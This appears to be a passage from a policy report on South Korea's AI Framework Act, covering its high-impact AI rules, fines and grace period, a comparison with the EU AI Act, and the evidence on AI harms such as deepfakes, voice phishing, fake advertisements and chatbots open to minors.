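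Lee's reading fits the example better, since nobody at the company looked at 900 of the applications. The Act's definition also has no condition about full automation. The exemption comes from the ministry's interpretation, so the ministry could drop it without asking the Assembly.

A company that cannot decide whether its product is high-impact may ask the ministry, enclosing a description of the product and its training data. The answer can take a long time, and Lee advises companies to allow for this when planning a launch. A company that decides its product is not high-impact should keep its reasons in writing, because otherwise it can't prove that it checked.

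For a high-impact tool, Article 34 also requires the company to have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the main criteria behind the results, measures to protect users, and a human supervisor whose contact details it publishes. For the ranking software, complying could mean testing whether it marks down women who took a career break.

But it is unclear who would owe these things to the applicants. The Act puts duties on companies that develop AI or offer products or services based on it. The software maker clearly has duties, but the applicants are not its customers. The car-parts maker only uses the tool, and ZDNet Korea reported that the Act has no equivalent of the European category for organisations that use AI.

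Critics still complained in November 2026 that the Act does not make clear who has which duties, according to ZDNet Korea. They also said it lacks procedures for settling liability and compensating victims when AI acts by itself and causes an accident. The privacy law does give applicants some protection because it grants people rights to information and consent concerning AI, as *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) explains.

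### Fines and the grace period

The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, a little over $20,000, according to KBS World. It can fine companies that fail to tell users about the AI, foreign companies that fail to appoint a required representative in Korea, and companies that ignore an order to stop or correct a violation. A software maker that never wrote a risk plan would therefore receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored it.

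Such a fine is too small to deter many companies. If the safeguards for one product cost 50 million won, a company that cared only about money would break the rules and save by paying the fine instead. Companies may still comply to protect their reputation or satisfy customers, but the fine adds little incentive.

In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will in principle neither investigate companies nor fine them. Lee points out that the duties already apply and only the penalties are on hold. Still, a company that ignores its duties has little to fear from the ministry before 22 January 2027. In 2026, the year the newspaper's count covers, the Act therefore depended almost entirely on companies' willingness to follow it.

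### About ten requests by September

Seoul Shinmun reported that by mid-September 2026, companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether a product was high-impact. That is roughly one request for every 180 companies covered by the Act.

The number does not measure how many high-impact systems exist. The ministry accepts a request only if a company has reviewed its product and is still unsure, so companies that are certain either way are not counted. The ministry's narrow reading also gives companies little reason to ask. A firm that sells hiring software could conclude from Kim's statement in January that its product was exempt. Asking takes time and may bring extra duties, and a company that does not ask faces almost no risk during the grace period.

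The ten or so requests suggest that the ministry has had few real cases from which to learn which systems should count as high-impact. They do not show that companies ignore the Act, since some may have decided that their products are high-impact and followed the rules without asking. A better measure of compliance would be the number of companies that have published contact details for the supervisor of a high-impact system, which researchers could collect from company websites.

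Companies turn to the ministry's support desk far more often, so at least some of them are trying to comply. The desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency, according to the Electronic Times article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Even with detailed guidelines, companies were confused about labelling AI output and recognising high-impact AI.

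The ministry is revising its two guidelines on high-impact AI, one on identifying it and one on the duties that follow. It is collecting cases of AI's side effects to make the criteria more specific. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish the results by the middle of that year. The grace period could also end in January. Unless the ministry extends it, companies may risk fines under guidelines that are only a few weeks old, or under the current ones, which the ministry is about to replace.

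### The ethics principles of August 2026

The government also relies on guidance without penalties. In August 2026 it announced national ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), which Article 27 of the Act provides for. Their three values are human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. The seven principles that follow from these values are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The principles are not legally binding or ranked. When two of them conflict, the people involved are supposed to balance them to suit the case.

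The explanatory notes are more specific. Under them, suppliers should prevent overdependence by checking whether a service's design encourages people to rely on it too much, and users should review what AI produces. The government should keep examining how overdependence affects judgement, creativity and learning, which is close to the research that the psychologist Hahn So-won finds lacking. But the notes create no new duties and come with no money, so the government would still need to fund a project to follow its own advice.

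Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told The Korea Times that there are "no sanctions for not following" the principles, as Lee (2026) reported in *[COVER STORY] Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. An industry official said developers obviously have to do most of these things anyway, and expected little practical effect. In Lee's *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (2026), Choi argued that very prescriptive principles could become less useful because ethical problems differ so much between services and industries. He would prefer industries and companies to write their own codes of conduct rather than have more detailed principles.

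The government responds that checklists for each sector and guidance based on real cases will follow, and the Education Ministry plans similar guidelines for schools. A checklist can help a small company that wants to behave well but has no lawyers. It does much less about a company that doesn't care, and the 165 reports that AI companies left unanswered at the Media Commission suggest that relying on companies' goodwill is not always enough.

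The government could give the checklists more force by making them a condition for selling AI to public bodies. So far it has concentrated on getting those bodies to buy AI. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 give AI products priority in public purchasing, Money Today reported. Officials are not liable for mistakes in buying these products unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This should make officials less afraid of new technology, but also gives them less reason to check it carefully. The amendments also let the government help more groups pay to use AI, including job seekers, farmers and women returning to work.

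### How the European Union's law differs

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk. *유럽연합 인공지능법이 한국 사회보장에 주는 함의* (김 and 신, 2025) explains that the Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems have to meet detailed requirements, systems such as chatbots mainly have to be transparent, and few or no requirements apply to most other AI. The table compares the European Act with the Korean Act, using the 2024 European text (Council of the EU, 2024) and the later change to its timetable.

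| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Several, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Exempt if a person makes the final decision, in the ministry's January reading | High-risk |
| Employers that use such software | Duties unclear | Must supervise it and tell applicants about it |
| Highest fine | 30 million won | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
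| Start of duties for hiring tools | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | December 2027 |

European rules are clearer on hiring tools and classify software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The exemptions for minor tasks do not apply to systems that build profiles of individuals, so a manager's signature would not exempt the software in the example. The rules also place duties on the employer, which stands between the software maker and the applicants.

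Korea's single limit on fines, 30 million won, is fairly serious for a start-up but trivial for a large technology company. The European limit for breaking the rules on high-risk AI depends on company size. It is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of 10 trillion won could be fined 300 billion won, ten thousand times the Korean maximum. For small companies the lower of the two limits applies, so one with sales of 2 billion won could be fined at most 60 million won, twice the Korean maximum.

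Europe has been slower to apply its rules. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August of that year. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is August 2028. So in late 2026, a company with a biased hiring tool faces little risk of a fine under either law.

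### A stricter law and its cost to small companies

Some people in Korea want a law with a stronger regulatory purpose, similar to the European one, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Their case is strongest where people cannot choose whether to deal with AI. In a report for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025), the Korean group Jinbonet describes welfare systems that monitor older people's health, look for benefit fraud and identify people who may need help. The group raises concerns about privacy and consent and calls for proper safeguards. Competition will not protect someone who depends on benefits, because they can't move to a welfare office with better software. The same is largely true of job applicants, but less so of someone choosing a photo app.

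The argument against a stricter law is that it would burden small companies most. In a survey before the Act took effect, start-ups and other companies said the burdens included the criteria for high-impact AI, the demands for transparency about data and the labelling of output. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large companies. If a risk plan costs 50 million won, that is 5% of sales for a company that sells 1 billion won a year and 0.05% for one that sells 100 billion.

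The American think tank ITIF argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that even the present Act is too blunt, because its broad definitions could direct oversight at the wrong systems and hold back innovation. ITIF wants the rules to cover only AI that creates new kinds of problems. This would spare many harmless products, but AI can also do great damage by repeating old problems. Hiring was unfair long before AI, for example, and a biased hiring tool can repeat the same unfairness thousands of times.

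Exempting small companies is not a good solution, because a company of ten people can write software that ranks a million applicants. The state could instead pay for part of their testing, or test products for them. That would keep the protection and reduce the burden on small companies, but it would require public money. A stricter law would then need a larger safety budget, so it could hardly justify having none.

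The ministry and the Assembly are considering changes that would tighten the Act and others that would loosen it. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group to work on reforms and gave it several examples. The stricter ones include defining organisations that put AI to use, creating a government register of high-impact systems, and requiring the publication of impact assessments for public-sector AI. A more lenient one would limit the high-impact category to AI "intended" for the listed fields, whereas the Act now covers any AI used in them. If a manager then used an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, the chatbot's maker could argue that it never intended the product for hiring. The ministry planned to bring proposals to the Strategy Committee in the last quarter of 2026.

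Legislators are moving faster. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. None had got beyond the early stages by then. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants AI that assigns tasks to workers or manages them to count as high-impact. Kim Hyun, the Democratic Party member who opposes slower AI development, wants companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Kim Woo-young, who told the audit that control matters most, proposed ending the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.

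### Who can direct the ministries

Overdependence, fraud and job losses concern several ministries at once, so someone has to decide which of them should act and pay. The Strategy Committee seems the obvious choice. It coordinates AI policy, and a September 2025 decree also requires it to check whether ministries carry that policy out. The law firm Shin & Kim expected it to go beyond giving advice and become a real strategic body. A January 2026 amendment then wrote its larger membership and mandate into the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

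The committee has no money to carry out policy and cannot make ministries follow its decisions. More than half of its 13 legal functions aim to promote industry, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Its influence depends mostly on the president, who promised before the election to lead AI policy personally. According to the committee's AI Action Plan, vice-ministers responsible for AI also meet in a council under the president's senior secretary for AI. This arrangement may work well for goals the president mentions often, such as buying GPUs, but a ministry that neglects a study of loneliness will probably feel much less pressure.

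Yoo Hyun-jae, a communication professor at Sogang University, wants to give the committee "real authority". He told the newspaper that it should be a command centre for both technology and problems such as overdependence and people's growing reliance on AI for knowledge. The Assembly would have to change the law, for example to let the committee review ministries' AI spending requests before the finance authorities cut them. Such a review might have helped the Media Commission defend its internet ethics education. A weaker option would be to make ministries explain publicly why they rejected the committee's advice.

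A committee created to promote AI may do a poor job of guarding against its harms. Bae Kyung-hoon is both science minister and a vice chair of the committee, so he would help judge his own ministry's priorities. The committee could just as easily use binding powers to order a ministry to drop a safeguard that slows the industry. South Korea has separated such roles before. In 2011, it moved nuclear safety regulation out of the science ministry, which also promoted nuclear research, and into a separate commission.

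The objection is more serious for regulation than for research funding. A committee that wants Korea to succeed in AI has a reason to be lenient with Korean companies, but less reason to block a study of chatbots and children. The committee could ensure that such studies get funding, while an independent regulator handles enforcement.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the privacy law, already does part of that job. But FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes difficulties in aligning the commission's work with the Science Ministry's. Giving another regulator a larger role could make coordination harder, and small companies would suffer most if regulators gave them different instructions.

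### Too few officials

A law can make companies pay for safeguards, but the state still has to pay people to check them. The Science Ministry's AI policy office had 74 staff in 2026, up from 49 before a reorganisation, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). They handle policy, safety, training, data, infrastructure and support for industry. Only five of them run the main computing projects, worth around 6 trillion won. Even if all 74 worked only on enforcing the Act, each would have about 24 companies to monitor.

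The Science Ministry cannot simply hire more people, because the Interior Ministry controls the number of government posts and the government has been trying to keep that number steady. The Interior Ministry's office for AI and digital government has 190 staff. It says comparing this number with the Science Ministry's staffing is misleading, since many of the 190 work on things like mobile identity cards and few work only on AI. Some ministries also reportedly avoid joint AI work by saying it falls outside their responsibilities, which leaves more for the Science Ministry to do.

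The shortage will matter more when the grace period ends. Investigating a hiring tool requires someone who can test whether it treats similar applicants differently, and the ministry already has trouble recruiting AI specialists. Twenty more investigators at 100 million won each would cost 2 billion won a year, somewhat more than the two dedicated projects. They might prevent more harm than either project, but their salaries would probably fall under the ministry's general staff costs, so they could easily be left out of a count of AI projects.

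## What is known about AI harms in Korea and the response to them

Evidence on AI harms in Korea is uneven. Police count deepfake crimes, and state auditors have tested how well officials block the deepfakes. Losses from telephone fraud are large, but the official totals don't separate losses from calls that used AI. The best evidence on how AI affects learning comes from other countries.

### Sexual deepfakes

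A sexual deepfake puts a real person's face into sexual images or video. Sexual deepfakes drew national attention in 2024, after cases at Seoul National University and Inha University and among groups of school pupils. 백 and 박 (2025) point out in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* that victims have included soldiers, students and ordinary adults, but that most victims and offenders are in their teens or twenties.

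The National Police Agency recorded 4,413 online sex crimes in the year to October 2025, and 1,553 of them (35%) involved deepfakes. About six in ten deepfake suspects were teenagers. The deepfake count partly reflects a police campaign and a 2024 change in the law that also criminalized possessing or watching sexual deepfakes. It leaves out victims who never went to the police or never learned that the images existed.

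*Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (Kim, 2026) reports that Naver, Google, Kakao, Meta and other companies deleted or blocked about 141,000 illegal sexual items in 2025, 22.2% fewer than the year before. The government regards the fall as a success for its preventive measures. The fall is weak evidence that deepfakes are becoming rarer, however, because platforms may have found less of what was posted, and the total includes other illegal footage as well as deepfakes.

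### Why blocked sites stayed open

When a site with sexual deepfakes is abroad, Korean officials usually can't close it, so they try to stop people in Korea from reaching it. The Broadcasting Media Communications Review Committee, a content review body separate from the Media Commission, collects site addresses from victims' reports and police referrals. It sends them to nine telecommunications companies to block, and later checks whether the blocks work.

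The companies mostly did not block the sites that the committee asked them to block in 2024. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, tried to open a random sample of 1,000 of the 23,107 sites on three companies' networks. In January 2026 it reported that 854 of them opened on at least one network, according to KBS World's *Many Deepfake Porn Sites Still Accessible despite Gov’t Blocking Requests*. The sample has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so close to 20,000 of the 23,107 sites were probably still open on at least one network.

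The auditors found that the companies never added 173 of the 854 sites to their block lists, because the committee's emails went to spam folders or failed to arrive after server errors, as 동아일보's *감사원 “딥페이크 음란물 사이트 85% 접속 차단 안돼* (2026) explains. The other 681 sites were on the lists but remained accessible because the traffic passed through a content delivery network.

A content delivery network keeps copies of websites on servers in many places so that pages load faster. A telecommunications company's filter checks each connection against a list of blocked addresses. If a page comes from a delivery network, the filter may detect only a connection to the network's server and let the page through. Blocking the server would also cut off the many lawful sites it carries.

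The lost emails explain little of why 85% of the sampled sites still opened. About 827 of the sites were presumably on the lists, and 681 of those (82%) still opened. If the 173 missing sites had been listed and blocked at the same rate, only about 30 of them would have been blocked, and the share of open sites would have fallen from 85% to roughly 82%.

Between June 2024 and May 2025, the committee's own checks found 7,250 sites that the companies had not blocked, but it did not ask them again to block the sites, 동아일보 reported. The Board told the committee to improve how it sends its lists, and told the agencies concerned to find ways to identify and block traffic routed through overseas servers.

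More money would not have fixed the problems with the emails or the lack of follow-up. A shared system that confirms that every address was received would be cheap, and sending a second request costs almost nothing. Better filters need research funding, but no filter removes the images for viewers outside Korea.

In August 2026 the committee blocked 64 overseas sites that use AI to make sexual images of real people, according to OECD's *South Korea Blocks 64 AI Deepfake Porn Sites for Rights Violations* (2026). Blocking a site that makes such images could prevent more harm than blocking one that shows them, if the block works. If these blocks failed at the rate found in the audit, users could still open about 55 of the 64 sites.

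### Faster detection

Other agencies look for the images themselves. In March 2026, the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family launched a system that searches about 20,000 websites for sexual exploitation material, including deepfakes, and asks the sites to delete it. The system takes less than a minute per case, according to the OECD's *South Korea Deploys AI System for Automated Detection and Removal* (2026). Kim (2026) reported in *Police deploy an AI detection program to tackle sexual exploitation materials* that a police program cuts investigation time from 320 hours to three.

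These are large gains, and they came from projects that the newspaper did not count as dedicated. But sites may not comply with deletion requests, and those that make money from sexual deepfakes have little reason to. The number of images removed, and how soon they return, would measure success better than processing time.

Agencies can also share tools. The Interior Ministry helped develop a deepfake detection model for the June 2026 local elections after more than 10,000 illegal AI-made election items circulated during the 2025 presidential campaign (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*). Korean law bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, so that total does not show how many items deceived anyone. The ministry later agreed with the Gender Equality Ministry and the Media Commission to use a deepfake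 analysis model against sexual crimes (The Asia Business Daily, 2026, *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes*).

ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that deepfake detectors perform poorly on fakes made with methods they were not trained on, and that ways around a new detector appear almost as soon as the detector does. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new fakes and retraining their models. A one-year project like the Science Ministry's deepfake trial can show that a detector works in December, but keeping it working the following year requires more funding.

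### Telephone fraud

Losses from voice phishing in Korea passed 1 trillion won in 2025, according to police figures. The police sort cases by the trick the caller uses, such as pretending to be a prosecutor or offering a loan, not by whether the caller used AI.

It is hard to tell reliably which scams used AI. A criminal might use it to imitate a daughter's voice, or only to write a more convincing script, and the victim usually has no recording to examine afterwards. AI's share of the losses could be tiny or substantial. If it were 1%, it would be 10 billion won a year, seven times what the two projects that address AI harms receive.

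The Science Ministry's planned phishing service will collect data on fraudulent calls, which might help estimate how many involve cloned voices. Experts could check a random sample of recordings each year. This would cost far less than building a detector, and the government would learn whether it needs one.

On 26 June 2026 the Media Commission held the first meeting of a ten-agency body against AI crime. Its members include the police, the Financial Services Commission and the Justice Ministry. The body's plan covers prevention, detection, investigation, compensation for victims and measures against repeat offences, according to Shin & Kim. A single fraud can involve a telephone company, a bank and an online platform, each under a different regulator, so a joint body makes sense. It is too early to tell whether the body has reduced losses.

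Teaching people to recognise fakes, as the legislator Kim Hyun proposes, may help less than hoped. *AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026), a survey by the polling company Hankook Research, found that 73% of people in their twenties believed they could tell AI-made images and videos from real ones, but people of all ages had trouble doing so. People who overestimate their judgement may be easier to fool, and fakes will probably keep improving faster than people can learn to spot them. Advice that doesn't depend on spotting a fake, such as hanging up and calling the relative back, should stay useful for longer.

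### Invented doctors in advertisements

Consumers have asked the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition and advertising law, to find out whether the people in health supplement advertisements are real experts or AI-generated. 국민일보's *“진짜 의사 맞나요?”… AI 광고 범람에 규제 강화* (2026) describes the commission's response, a labelling rule that took effect on 1 June 2026. An advertisement with an AI-generated person must carry a notice such as "this post contains a virtual person generated using AI".

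A clear label does not excuse a false claim. If an AI-made woman in an advertisement says a supplement cured her back pain, the seller may be breaking the law on fair advertising, because she doesn't exist and never took it. The commission can impose a penalty of up to 2% of the related sales if the advertisement misled consumers and distorted what they bought.

The maximum penalty is 2% of related sales, or 20 million won for a product with sales of 1 billion won. It exceeds the AI Framework Act's limit of 30 million won once related sales pass 1.5 billion won. But 2% is still low, because a fake doctor who raises sales by 10% could leave the seller better off even after paying the maximum.

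Honest advertisers will probably add the label, but sellers who deliberately invent doctors probably won't, so quick removal matters more for them. On 2 June the cabinet approved an amendment that lets the authorities rapidly delete or block advertisements with fake doctors, people posing as experts or manipulated before-and-after pictures. However, somebody still has to notice the advertisement in time, and sellers can easily post a new version.

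The rules on AI in advertisements come from several ministries. The Fair Trade Commission's rule covers AI-made people, while the AI Framework Act and the law on information networks cover deepfake video, AI voices and generated images. An advertisement that uses a cloned celebrity voice to recommend a supplement could involve three regulators. Choi Cheol, a professor of consumer economics at Sookmyung Women's University, told 국민일보 that gaps easily arise because no ministry is in overall charge.

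The evidence of harm here is mostly complaints. Nobody has established how many Korean advertisements use invented experts or how much buyers lose. The labelling rule is still justified because it costs little, and regularly checking a few thousand advertisements would show whether sellers obey it.

### Chatbots and minors

On 30 November 2026 the Review Committee designated 27 filters, modes and similar features of AI chat services as media harmful to young people. The services let users talk to fictional characters. SBS reported that some of the characters' pictures, profiles and opening scenes were sexual or treated female characters as sexual objects. In other cases the AI answered sexual messages with explicit descriptions. The committee judged that such content could harm young people's character and emotional development.

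The designation requires the operator to label the feature as harmful to young people and to keep minors out. 스포츠월드 reports that this includes checking that users are adults. Adults can still use the feature. The committee also urged operators to separate adult content from other content, filter user messages and AI replies, and improve how users report problems. It will issue a guideline on these measures.

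The committee's reasoning may matter more than the 27 designations. Reviewers can watch a film before deciding on its age rating, but nobody can review a chatbot's output in advance because it writes something new for each user. The committee decided that it can still review this output and that the operator is responsible for it, because the operator chooses the model, characters, situations and filters.

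The November decision goes further than the Media Commission did in January 2026. According to SBS, the commission's guide for AI companies warned that telecommunications law might not apply clearly to AI services, and that the meaning of "distributing" harmful information needed careful study. An operator could argue that a reply seen by only one person has not been distributed. The decision weakens that argument, but a court might still accept it.

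The decision does little to address emotional dependence. A teenager who spends five hours a night talking to an affectionate character is at risk of dependence even if the conversation never becomes sexual, and age checks on adult modes would not affect that teenager. A rule on dependence would need evidence about how much use is harmful and for whom, but Korea has little of the long-term research that could provide it.

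### Learning and overdependence

Hahn So-won, a psychologist who wants more balance in AI policy, says AI has clear adverse effects on learning and relationships. The government's August 2026 ethics principles reflect a similar concern.

In a 2024 survey of 726 Korean university students by the Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training, about 92% had used AI for assignments or research. In autumn 2025, Yonsei University uncovered widespread cheating in an online exam for a course of about 600 students on language processing and ChatGPT. Korea University and Seoul National University also found cheating with AI.

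These cases are good evidence that unsupervised exams have become a poor measure of what students know, but weaker evidence that students learn less, because some of those who cheated with AI would have cheated in other ways before AI was available. Comparing AI users with non-users would not settle whether students learn less either, since only about 8% of the students in the survey had not used AI.

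Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning the AI to people at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. Three trials of AI tutors, none of them in Korea, reported results in 2026.

The most favourable result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), which found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would lift a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about ten others, and it was more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most, so the tutor may also have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils. Google makes the tutor, so it had an interest in a good result.

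*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the online learning service Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about whether pupils choose to use such a tool than about how it affects those who use it often.

The third trial supports Hahn. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a student ranked 50th out of 100 to about 64th.

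Supervision might explain the difference between Sierra Leone and the American university. A teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while university students usually decide for themselves whether to ask for help or keep trying. But the students also differed in age, subject and country, and the Sierra Leonean pupils probably had less other help. Korean pupils, many of whom attend private cram schools, might gain less from a tutor than pupils who have no other help.

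Hahn's claim is therefore too strong if it means that AI generally harms learning. AI did harm learning in the university trial, but it can also help a great deal. The trials don't settle her worry about long-term effects, because the Sierra Leone trial lasted eight weeks and all three trials tested tools made for teaching. A student who has an ordinary chatbot write every essay for six years might do much worse. The trials also provide no evidence on friendships or loneliness.

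The Education Ministry could fairly easily run a Korean trial as part of its planned testing of AI services for schools. If more schools want a service than can have it in the first year, the ministry could select schools by lottery and compare their pupils' results with those of pupils at the schools that have to wait. Supervised exams without AI would show what pupils had learned.

### Errors in the government's own AI

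The January 2026 audit also examined AI that public bodies use. It was the first study in Korea to test such AI in practice before the AI Framework Act took effect, according to KBS World's *「性的ディープフェイク」 アクセス遮断しても85％閲覧可能*. The auditors found that public-sector systems performed worse because they lacked training data. They also concluded that the criteria and certification for high-impact AI did not properly reflect how people use it.

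KBS World reported that the auditors found problems in AI that screens loans, and that "intelligent CCTV", which watches camera footage for danger, was inaccurate. Without error rates, it is hard to judge how many people the faults affected. The kind of error also matters. A false alarm from a camera system sends a guard on an unnecessary trip, but if the system misses someone who has collapsed, that person may die.

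Seoul is spending 27.1 billion won to add generative AI to its cameras, nearly as much as the Science Ministry's draft 2027 budget allocated to AI safety and trust. The new system has greatly reduced false alarms and has detected a person who had fallen, according to the OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026). But a system that reacts less often will also produce fewer false alarms, so the city would need to test how many real emergencies the cameras miss to show that they have become safer.

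Data can be scarce even when there is money to collect it. The Science Ministry spent 1.63 trillion won on 908 sets of AI training data from 2017 to 2024, according to 경향신문's *1조6000억 쏟은 공공 AI 데이터 ‘거기서 거기’*, which covers a further audit that the Board published in August 2026. Nine of the 20 public bodies that had built the most data released it without an outside quality check. The Korea Expressway Corporation collected 2,680 road-camera images that AI could not learn from because they lacked location coordinates.

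Public bodies also paid for images similar to ones the Science Ministry had already produced, spending about 1.44 billion won in the examples that 세계일보 gives. That is a tiny part of the 1.63 trillion won, but slightly more than the two dedicated projects cost. More worryingly, when users reported errors in the data, NIA, the agency that builds the datasets for the ministry, closed the complaints on the grounds that the supplier had gone out of business.

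Better management could have prevented most of this. A public body can require an outside check before it pays a supplier and remain responsible for errors after the supplier closes. These precautions will matter more in 2027, when the Science Ministry plans to spend far more on training data.

People also need a way to challenge a wrong decision. A law that took effect on 28 August 2026 lets public bodies use AI in making policy and decisions, but its procedures for explanation, objection and human review are inadequate, according to 헤럴드경제's *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?…‘공공 AI’ 안전장치 숙제* (2026). A family that loses a benefit because of a faulty score might not learn that AI was involved, so it would not know what to dispute.

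An ethics standard for public bodies followed around the beginning of October. It keeps final responsibility with people when AI helps choose welfare recipients or decide on permits, and it calls for human supervision and redress after errors, 이데일리 reported. This is the right principle, but a legal right to an explanation and human review would protect the family more than a standard officials are expected to follow.

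The police are preparing their own safeguards as they expand their use of AI. According to Bizhankook, they have commissioned a 120-day study, for 41 million won (about $31,000), on how to assess AI's impact and manage its risks. The study could prevent a good deal of harm for its price if it leads the police to test a system for bias before using it.

### Which harms need money

The table sorts the harms by what the response seems to lack most.

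| Harm | Evidence from Korea | Main need |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Strong, from police records and an audit | Money for detection and filters, and better procedures for blocking |
| AI-assisted voice phishing | Large total losses, unknown AI share | Research to measure the AI share |
| Invented experts in advertisements | Complaints from consumers | Rules and quick removal |
| Sexual chatbots open to minors | 27 designated features | Rules and checks on operators |
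| Errors in government AI | An audit, without error rates | Rules on data quality, testing and appeals |
| Weaker learning | Heavy use and cheating, but no trials | Research |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Very little | Research |

Funding matters most for combating deepfakes because detectors need constant retraining as criminals change their methods, and faster detection gives investigators more cases to pursue.

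Rules for advertisements or loan systems cost less, but they need staff. NIA's eight employees for high-impact AI, who all have other duties, are supposed to guide companies, support impact assessments and prepare a system of inspections, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*. Hiring a few more people would probably do more to reduce harms of this kind than funding another technology project.

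Research also needs money, but not much compared with the AI budget. A study that followed 5,000 children and spent 500,000 won a year on testing and interviewing each of them would cost 2.5 billion won a year, less than the Science Ministry's deepfake trial. Over ten years it would cost 25 billion won, about what the ministry plans to pay for 65 of its new GPUs.
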